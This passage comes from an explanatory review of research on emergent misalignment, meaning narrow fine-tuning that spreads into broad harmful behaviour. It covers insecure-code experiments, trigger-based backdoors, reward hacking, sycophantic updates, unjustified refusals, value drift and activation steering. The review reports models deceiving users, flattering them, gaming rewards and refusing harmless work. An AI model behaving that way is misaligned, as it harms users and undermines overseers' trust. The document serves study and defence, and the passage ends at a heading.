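Matched controls help identify the cause. Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests, and it did not become misaligned, so training on programming was not enough to cause the effect. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misalignment on innocent questions. The insecure-code model showed that misalignment but usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is different from safety erosion.

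The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that users asked for code with security flaws, for example for teaching purposes. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

The researchers conclude that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. An assistant that hides a flaw in code for an unsuspecting programmer is behaving like someone careless or malicious, while one that supplies the same flaw to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. Training on either kind of example makes flawed code more likely, but only the first kind also fits a general tendency to harm users, which training may strengthen too.

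One referee in the *Peer Review File* proposed a simpler explanation. The teaching requests contain strong, harmless cues, and the model may have learned to write flawed code only when it sees those cues, without inferring anything about intent. The researchers replied by citing later experiments in which plausible bad advice misaligned models slightly more than absurd advice did. Those results make alarming vocabulary an unlikely cause, but they do not settle whether the model inferred intent or relied on the harmless cues. Under either explanation, the context around a training answer affects how far its influence spreads.

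*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the way a prompt presents harmful advice affects a model's answers even without training. When the prompt presented harmful financial or sports advice as demonstrations of how to answer, an LLM judge rated 26 to 28 percent of a sample of the model's answers as broadly misaligned. When the prompt presented the same text as a document, the judge rated none of the sampled answers that way, and human raters largely agreed. Few-shot prompting is therefore not always safe when the examples are harmful, although insecure code had no such effect in Graham and colleagues' prompts.

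A fine-tuned model can do well on standard questions and still be misaligned. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce a model that gives misaligned answers only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that some common countermeasures stop the misaligned answers on standard questions but not when such a trigger is present.

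### From lists of numbers to car repair

Training on data without code can also make a model give misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were common. This model gave misaligned answers, while models trained on numbers from an uninstructed or helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. Since the same model wrote the data and learned from it, some of the effect may be subliminal learning.

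The number-trained model misbehaved most when a question had the same format as its training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when told to reply in Python or JSON. Some that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when replying in Python. Operators should therefore test a fine-tuned model with questions in the format of its training examples as well as in ordinary conversation.

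The misalignment also appears in a model without earlier post-training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so they embedded the test questions in a programming task. The version trained on insecure code gave many more misaligned answers than the one trained on secure code. However, harmful text inside a program can count as both insecure code and misalignment, so the exact rates mean little.

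Bad advice in plain language has a stronger effect than code in many models. In *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice. One training answer tells a user preparing to kayak through rapids that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary". According to a summary of the results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, and even when training changed only one weight matrix through the smallest possible LoRA.

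Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a wider range of subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. It also wrote a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 questions, using a stricter judge than the original experiment's.

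Fine-tuning on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, possibly in part because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd or joking answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent. Subtle errors are the greater worry for an operator regardless, because a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

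Safety training gave no protection in these tests. A version of GPT-4o without it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers, can also cause the effect. Wang and colleagues used it on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or cars. Many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and in these experiments the effect was stronger in versions without safety training. Because a numerical reward carries far less information than thousands of written answers, Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something already present in the model, such as a misaligned persona learned in pretraining.

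### Which subjects and models are most affected

In *Thought crime* (2025), Chua, Betley and colleagues compared the effects of training on harmful data from different fields. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on each field. The advice figures and the GPT-4.1 code figure come from the *Peer Review File*, and Schreiber and Goldstein report the zero for code in Qwen3-32B.

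| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 48% |

The subject of the training data mattered a great deal in the weaker model and much less in GPT-4.1. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, all eight fields of advice had a similar effect, and code had a weaker one. They attribute this difference to how they generated the data rather than to code itself.

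Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of whether the code result holds in other models. They trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

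Code training made GPT-4o misaligned again in this study, but only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and another 3 with one. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 score worse. These results probably overstate the difference between code and medical training, since many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, which bad medical advice also teaches directly. On a separate test of common false beliefs, medical training made 7 of the 12 models less truthful, about the same proportion as code training did.

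The evidence on model size is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 after code training and 0.90 after medical training. The two open models that were consistently affected had 235 and 671 billion parameters. A later comparison of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters found no clear relationship with size, but it included no models as large as those two. An operator can't assume that a small model is safe, given Turner and colleagues' results with bad advice.

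### What counts as a misaligned answer

Much of the dispute concerns scoring. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers repeatedly, using different versions of the judge and slightly different rules, such as whether an answer exactly at the threshold counts. The share of answers scored as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. A threefold difference between two studies may therefore be due entirely to how they scored the answers.

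Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9 percent of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent of the time after training on answers with toilet themes. They argue that researchers should treat such rates as a baseline before attributing an effect to harmful data. Because the models and scoring methods differ, these rates don't explain GPT-4o's similar rate of 6 percent on the 48 questions. The secure-code control in the original study is the more suitable baseline for that result.

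Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, question what the judge is counting. They distinguish three things that a model trained on risky financial advice might do:

- give risky advice when a user asks about money, which is simply what it learned;
- bring up risky investments when a user asks an open question, such as what its wish is;
- express contempt for people on subjects unrelated to money.

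Hao and Andrews would call only the third of these emergent misalignment. The second is topic leakage, in which the training subject appears where it isn't relevant. An ordinary judge may count all three as emergent misalignment.

To distinguish leakage of training data from emergent misalignment, Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on five ordinary datasets: medical reasoning, finance questions, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. The usual judge found misalignment in several of the resulting models. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore leakage, the misalignment rates fell sharply. Many of the fiction model's bad answers were rambling stories in reply to serious questions. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod in one hole of an electrical outlet, which Hao and Andrews attribute to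 a small model's poor grasp of electricity. They found only traces of emergent misalignment, in the finance and fiction models.

Jan Betley, replying to their post, said that the original study had checked for leakage. Models trained on code sometimes answered unrelated questions with code, and the judge was instructed to label such answers separately. He argued that leakage matters a great deal for claims that one model is more misaligned than another, but little for whether the effect exists, since a researcher can read the answers and find clear cases. His point about comparisons applies to every ranking of models and subjects above.

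The wrong answer about the outlet would be just as dangerous to a user whatever its cause, so an operator also needs to know about leakage and lost knowledge. But these problems need different remedies from a general tendency to harm.

### Equal scores, different behavior

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with several of these objections at once. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, with the same settings throughout, and compared each result with its starting model on eight behaviors:

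- hallucination, or stating false things as fact;
- sycophancy;
- deception;
- discrimination;
- abusive content;
- hostility to humans;
- dangerous content;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The benchmark has 3,202 test items, compared with eight or 48 questions in earlier work. To exclude topic leakage, Domingues and colleagues dropped every item on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. Two judges from different companies scored the answers.

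Some behaviors are common before fine-tuning and have less room to increase. EMERGE therefore measures each change as a share of the possible increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Suppose a model shows deception in 60 percent of answers before training and 77 percent after. Its shift is the 17-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 40 points, or about 0.43. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model shows the behavior in every answer after training. The table gives average shifts over the thirteen datasets, along with the change in the share of coherent answers.

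| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | −23 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −11 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | −27 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | −14 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −17 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −13 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | −1 point |
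| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 points |

The matched controls showed almost no shift, so the harmful answers caused the change, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Susceptibility varied greatly between models. The two newest changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the added LoRA matrices left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from lost competence.

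Domingues and colleagues then gave all 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions. Scores correlated strongly with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84) but poorly predicted which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions even though discrimination had risen by 0.18, and models trained on wrong math answers scored zero even though deception had risen by 0.31.

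Wang and colleagues had noticed similar differences in GPT-4o. Responses from their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while responses from those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. An employment service that relies on a single misalignment score might therefore approve an assistant that has begun to mislead job seekers or treat them unequally.

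EMERGE does not establish what kind of change occurred. Deception showed the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets, and the judges score it against a reference answer or known fact. A model that had only learned to answer questions wrongly on any subject could therefore score badly without being generally malicious. That would still be harmful spillover, but a less dramatic change than "misalignment" suggests. The results also come from one training run per combination of model and dataset.

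### Response length and the appearance of repair

The other main dispute is about how easily a misaligned model returns to normal. Several teams have reported that a little training on good examples is enough to restore it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) suspected in *An Emergent Mirage* that something other than the quality of the examples caused the recovery.

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, and about 40 safe examples realigned it. In the last stage, the risky advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

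The study shows that a difference as superficial as length can change the outcome, but it covers one model and mainly one subject, so it is not evidence that repair fails in general. The objection affects claims about repair more than claims about the original damage, which Rao and colleagues reproduced.

### Data that an operator can defend

The central result has held up. Schreiber and Goldstein, Rao and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues all looked for weaknesses in it, and all found emergent misalignment in at least some models. Topic leakage can't explain why a model trained on code suggests hiring a hitman. Nor can general damage from fine-tuning be the explanation, since matched controls show almost no misalignment. The percentages are less reliable, because a rate of 20 or 40 percent applies to one combination of model, data, questions and judge and is a poor basis for predicting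 the rate in another.

These experiments are an especially poor basis for predicting the effects of a well-meant change in values. Their training data is harmful by design, while the employment service's 200 answers are lawful and accurate. Those answers are more like the data used for the controls, which were trained on secure code or correct advice and hardly became misaligned. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers who discovered the effect agree that it is unlikely when practitioners curate their data carefully. However, the controls do not show that good data has no spillover, because these tests would not detect the political drift that Graham and colleagues found.

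Mistakes are a more realistic danger. Suppose some of the 200 answers rely on a repealed law and tell employers that they may withhold pay. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 and found mild misalignment once 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong. With insecure code, misalignment appeared at 75 percent. If the health figure carried over, about 50 bad answers among the 200 would cause a similar effect. This is only a rough estimate because the datasets differ in size and subject, and Wang and colleagues warn that much smaller fractions of bad data have altered models in other research.

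Language models also wrote most of the harmful datasets, whereas the service's staff write their own answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. The incoherence makes this result hard to interpret, but the result is still a reason to test a model trained on staff-written answers, even when every answer is correct.

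The hardest cases are policies that an operator considers legitimate but that require the assistant to work against its users. A state might train a model to deny that a benefit exists, or to steer people away from a lawful complaint. Such answers resemble the insecure code with hidden flaws, because the user asks in good faith and unknowingly receives something harmful. If the explanation based on implied intent is right, training on such answers could also make the model less honest on other subjects. None of these experiments tested such a policy, but the risk would depend on how the answers affect the user, whatever the operator's reasons.

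## What developers have seen in their own training

Most of the experiments so far used datasets that researchers built or chose to test for an effect. Companies that train models for the public have also reported unintended changes. Most documented cases come from these developers, and few from operators who adapt a finished model. A developer keeps its earlier versions and sees how millions of people use each one. An employment service with a single fine-tuned assistant has far less to compare and little reason to publish.

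Developers' reports can show that spillover occurs in practice, but not how often, because companies mostly investigate behavior changes that somebody noticed. The reports also rarely identify the cause, because a real update combines several changes and usually has no matched control.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but the model became sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

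OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

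The update did well on nearly all of OpenAI's checks, including most tests of ability and behavior. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a small user trial, people seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

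The problem was clear two days after the release, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems of personality and honesty as grounds for blocking a release.

This case is only weak evidence against the containment assumption. Users rate answers on every subject, so OpenAI did not train a value in one domain and then see it spread to others. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiments, which had a control, are better evidence that making a model friendlier makes it agree more with false beliefs. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence that even one of the best-equipped developers can miss a change that becomes obvious within days.

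### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A later case concerns a trivial habit but is better evidence of spillover, because OpenAI had trained the behavior under only one condition. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded answers for fitting this personality only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that this reward also favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

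OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT using "goblin" more often after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of the word rose by 175 percent. With GPT-5.4, the habit had grown enough for the company to trace its source. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as other responses.

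The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the words during training both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 4 to 8 percent with the prompt, it might rise from 0.05 to 0.1 percent without it. An operator who tested a few hundred ordinary answers would probably see no change.

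The habit then passed to later models through their training data. OpenAI uses some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5's examples included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of goblins.

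OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so other causes may have contributed, but the parallel increase makes transfer the most likely explanation. This is a good reason not to assume that a value trained only under an operator's own system prompt will stay confined to that prompt. Mentions of goblins were also easy to count, whereas the employment service could not find a drift in its model's views on prison sentences by searching for a word.

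### Cheating and misplaced habits

More serious behavior can also spread from a developer's own training environments. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a model that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's production coding environments, which means it earned high scores without doing the tasks as intended. As in the o3-mini experiments, the model learned to misbehave from a reward instead of from example answers. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of how values change in training, cites this work as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment on unrelated tasks.

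*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as an observation of the effect "in the wild". That phrase fits the training environments, which were production environments, better than the study as a whole, because the model was a research model. The study shows what such training can do, but not how often the assistants people use have changed in this way.

Murray and colleagues looked for milder habits in released models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly recombined features of prompts that had triggered failures. For each model and type of failure, they scored 75 of the resulting answers. In the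 refusal search, all of GPT-5.1's scored answers were unjustified refusals, compared with 13 percent for Gemini 3 and 1 percent for Opus 4.5. Because the search selects for failures, these figures do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. But the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time when the researchers reworded the most effective prompts and sampled new answers.

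Murray and colleagues attribute these habits to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behavior. If the prompts in a coding set happen to be unusually formal, the model may learn to answer formal questions with code. They checked this idea in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, and traced many failures to accidental patterns in the supervised fine-tuning examples. The employment service could create such a pattern if all 200 of its questions come from employers and use official language. The assistant may then apply the policy to any question in official language and ignore it when a job seeker writes casually.

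### Values at each stage of an open model's training

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's investigations, because the company keeps its training data private. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published their training data and a copy of the model from each stage, so researchers can see which stage changed which behavior.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks 265 values in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo, using 43,960 user requests that each force an implicit choice between two values. An LLM judge compares Olmo's answer with sample answers that support or oppose each value, and the results produce a ranking, much as chess games produce player ratings. Supervised fine-tuning raised values related to safety, such as suitability for the user's age. Preference training with DPO then lowered them and raised others, such as goal orientation and luxury. The final round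 of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it used only tasks with checkable answers.

These shifts may largely reflect a single change in how often the model refuses requests. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the sample answer that shows the strongest support is a refusal. If training makes a model refuse less, it will appear to care less about intellectual property, children's ages and trauma all at once. The researchers built a second test without refusals, and the values still moved together, though less closely. An operator who sees ten values fall after fine-tuning should therefore check whether the model is refusing less before concluding that its values have changed broadly.

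Separate tests with harmful requests confirm the loss of caution. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including a chat branch and a branch that reasons in writing before it answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe final answers to harmful requests from two benchmarks.

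| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Chat, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Chat, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Reasoning, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the rate of unsafe responses in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the chat version had been after supervised fine-tuning. Compared with that version, the final chat model's rate was twice as high on AILuminate but less than a point higher on SORRY-Bench. Both final models were still much safer than the pretrained model.

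Olmo 3's preference data appears to be responsible for its greater compliance with harmful requests, because the data had the same effect on other models. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained four Olmo and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on this public dataset, called Dolci. After DPO, all four complied with more harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was an improvement.

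In Llama 3.1 8B, the same data had narrower effects that few testers would look for. The model became more flattering when users asked speculative physics questions, and it added more web links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. Bhalla and colleagues had predicted these changes before training by comparing the preferred and rejected answers. The groups of examples behind such predictions often made up only about 0.1 percent of the dataset, so a careful reader of a random sample would probably miss them.

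Training a model to prefer the safer of two answers can make it less safe. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that Olmo became less safe when trained on a public dataset about harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. An operator who prepares preference pairs should therefore compare the preferred answers with the starting model's own answers as well as with the rejected ones.

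In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained, and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' political stances early and strongly, in a direction that depended on the dataset. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it instead on Alpaca's everyday requests raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

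Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference training does little to alter these stances. Their DPO results mostly support this, with changes of up to 13 points on three topics, but a variant called SimPO made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. They attribute the generally weak effect to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with a clear difference in values, preference training did change the models' stances. This agrees with the Olmo results, because the answers in Dolci's pairs differed in how readily they complied. An operator who writes pairs to teach a policy deliberately creates a clear difference, and so should expect a larger effect than standard data produces.

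### Audits of released fine-tunes

Operators rarely describe their own training, but many people publish fine-tuned models. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted 49,982 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that had valid settings files for LoRA and similar fine-tuning methods. Auditors have compared only a tiny share of such models with the models they were fine-tuned from.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited eight public relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B. Average safety scores fell by 4.9 points in the Llama group and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen group. One of the eight Llama models is the pretrained version from before Meta's chat training. Without it, the average fall is 3.1 points. The sample also includes models whose makers removed refusals or trained on harmful data, so it does not represent the models that ordinary operators produce.

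Results varied widely around the averages. A Qwen model fine-tuned to call software functions scored 18 points higher on safety but 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests, so the main change was that it refused more often. Developers' published descriptions of their models, including any safety notes, did not predict the results well.

Medicine is the sector with the most evidence here, and the results are mixed:

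- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, found lower safety scores in two medical models than in the Qwen3 models their makers started from: 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller pair and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger.
- In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe answers and a medical fine-tune of it scored 4.8, while another medical model, OpenBioLLM-8B, scored 61.8.
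- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical became safer than its starting model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

*TRIDENT* (2025) extends the comparison to law and finance and finds that specialized models often fail to meet basic expectations that strong general models meet. But unless each specialized model is compared with the model it was fine-tuned from, this gap may reflect a weaker starting model as much as the fine-tuning.

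*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that Typhoon-Llama3-8B and Nordic-Llama3-8B, both adapted for local use, were more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than Llama 3 8B. A state might sponsor this kind of adaptation. The finding concerns safety, and it does not show whether adapting the models to a language or culture also affected their stances on subjects where their makers had not intended any change.

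The closest result to a measure of values comes from *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026). Researchers gave Qwen3-8B and a medical fine-tune of it 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic group. The fine-tuned model's judgments were biased in 13 pairs and the starting model's in 6. With only 40 pairs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). A single audit also misses variation between random seeds, which *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) confirmed across 150 fine-tuned models.

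There is therefore little evidence yet on value spillover in released fine-tunes. Auditors would need the exact starting model, the training examples and a statement of which answers the operator meant to change to measure it. To identify the cause, they would also need a matched control and several training runs. The employment service could provide most of this with little effort by publishing its 200 answers, the name of its starting model and both models' answers to a common set of questions.

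## Evidence from inside models on why changes spread

Comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning can show that a change has spread, but not why. An operator who knew why could predict which subjects were at risk before any training. Researchers have therefore looked for the cause in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Most of them study emergent misalignment, because harmful data produces so much of it. They don't yet agree on the cause of such broad generalization, which Domingues and colleagues still described as contested in November 2026.

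### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers.

Such a list describes a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions, just as two numbers describe a point on a map. Some directions in this space correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as sarcasm. To find such a direction, researchers can have the model read two sets of texts that differ in one property, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. If h is an activation and v is a direction of length 1, the strength of the property is the dot product h · v. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the strength is 3.

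A direction may accompany a behavior without causing it. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model is working:

adding a direction: new h = h + αv

removing a direction: new h = h − (h · v)v

In the example, adding v with a strength α of 2 gives (5, 4), and removing it gives (0, 4). The model then finishes its answer from the changed numbers. If adding v makes a normal model misbehave, and removing it makes a misaligned model behave, then v probably helps cause the misbehavior. Any large change can disturb a model, so a good experiment also tests random directions.

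### Why training prefers a general change

A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to be reckless about money or reckless about everything, since both fit the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the model's internal representations for the narrow lesson and another for the general one. Models trained on different harmful datasets converged on the same general direction. The researchers got models to learn the narrow direction by penalizing changes on other subjects.

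The general solution achieved a lower loss, meaning the model gave the training answers a higher probability. It was also more robust to small disturbances. It had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining, which suggests that the model already relied on this direction before fine-tuning.

Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict emergent misalignment, so an operator should not trust its own sense of which lessons are narrow. The employment service wants to teach "recommend published pay scales", but most of its 200 answers would also fit "take the worker's side" or "lean left". Soligo and colleagues studied harmful data, so it is an open question whether these broader lessons have the same advantages.

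### How a penalty makes the narrow change learnable

The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In its standard form, training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ × KL penalty

task loss = −average of log p(answer | question) over the training examples

KL penalty = average over outside prompts x of the sum, over possible answers y, of p₀(y | x) × log[p₀(y | x) ÷ p(y | x)]

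p is the probability under the model in training, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The task loss falls as the model learns the examples. The KL penalty is zero when the two models answer the outside prompts with identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. λ sets the penalty's weight. Nobody has to write ideal answers to the outside prompts, because the starting model supplies the target. The beta setting in DPO also keeps a model close to its earlier behavior, but it uses the training questions rather than outside prompts.

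A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows the effect. Let g be its general recklessness and n its recklessness about money only:

score on money questions = −3 + 2g + n

score on other questions = −3 + 2g

probability of a reckless answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Both g and n start at zero, so the model gives reckless answers 5 percent of the time. The 2 in front of g is an assumption that represents the general solution's greater efficiency. All the training examples are reckless answers about money. Since g has twice the effect on the score that n has, each training step raises g twice as much as n. When the score on money questions reaches +3, g is 2.4 and n is 1.2.

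| Solution | g | n | Reckless about money | Reckless elsewhere | Task loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 3.05 | 0 |
| General | 2.4 | 1.2 | 95% | 86% | 0.05 | 1.68 |
| Narrow, same size of change | 0 | 2.7 | 43% | 5% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Narrow, larger change | 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |

Every training example was about money, yet the general solution makes the model reckless in 86 percent of its answers on other topics. A narrow solution, which makes the model reckless only about money, fits the training data much worse when the change to the model is the same size. It can fit just as well only if the change is more than twice as large, so ordinary training reaches the general solution first.

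With the penalty included and λ set to 1, the general solution has a total loss of 1.73, and the larger narrow solution has a total loss of 0.05. Training now reduces the loss by lowering g and raising n to compensate. The narrow solution was also available without the penalty, but the general solution had an advantage that the penalty removes. The penalty removes it only for subjects that the outside prompts cover, so an operator worried about prison sentences would need to include prompts about them.

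Changing the learning-rate schedule does not seem to reduce misalignment much unless the model also fits its training data less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many different schedules. They looked for a run that fit the training data as well as another run but stayed better aligned. On their larger sets of test questions, the biggest difference in alignment between such runs was about 4 points out of 100. In general, the better a model fit the harmful data, the more misaligned it became. Comparisons between datasets can therefore mislead if one model has learned its data more thoroughly than the other.

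### Personas learned in pretraining

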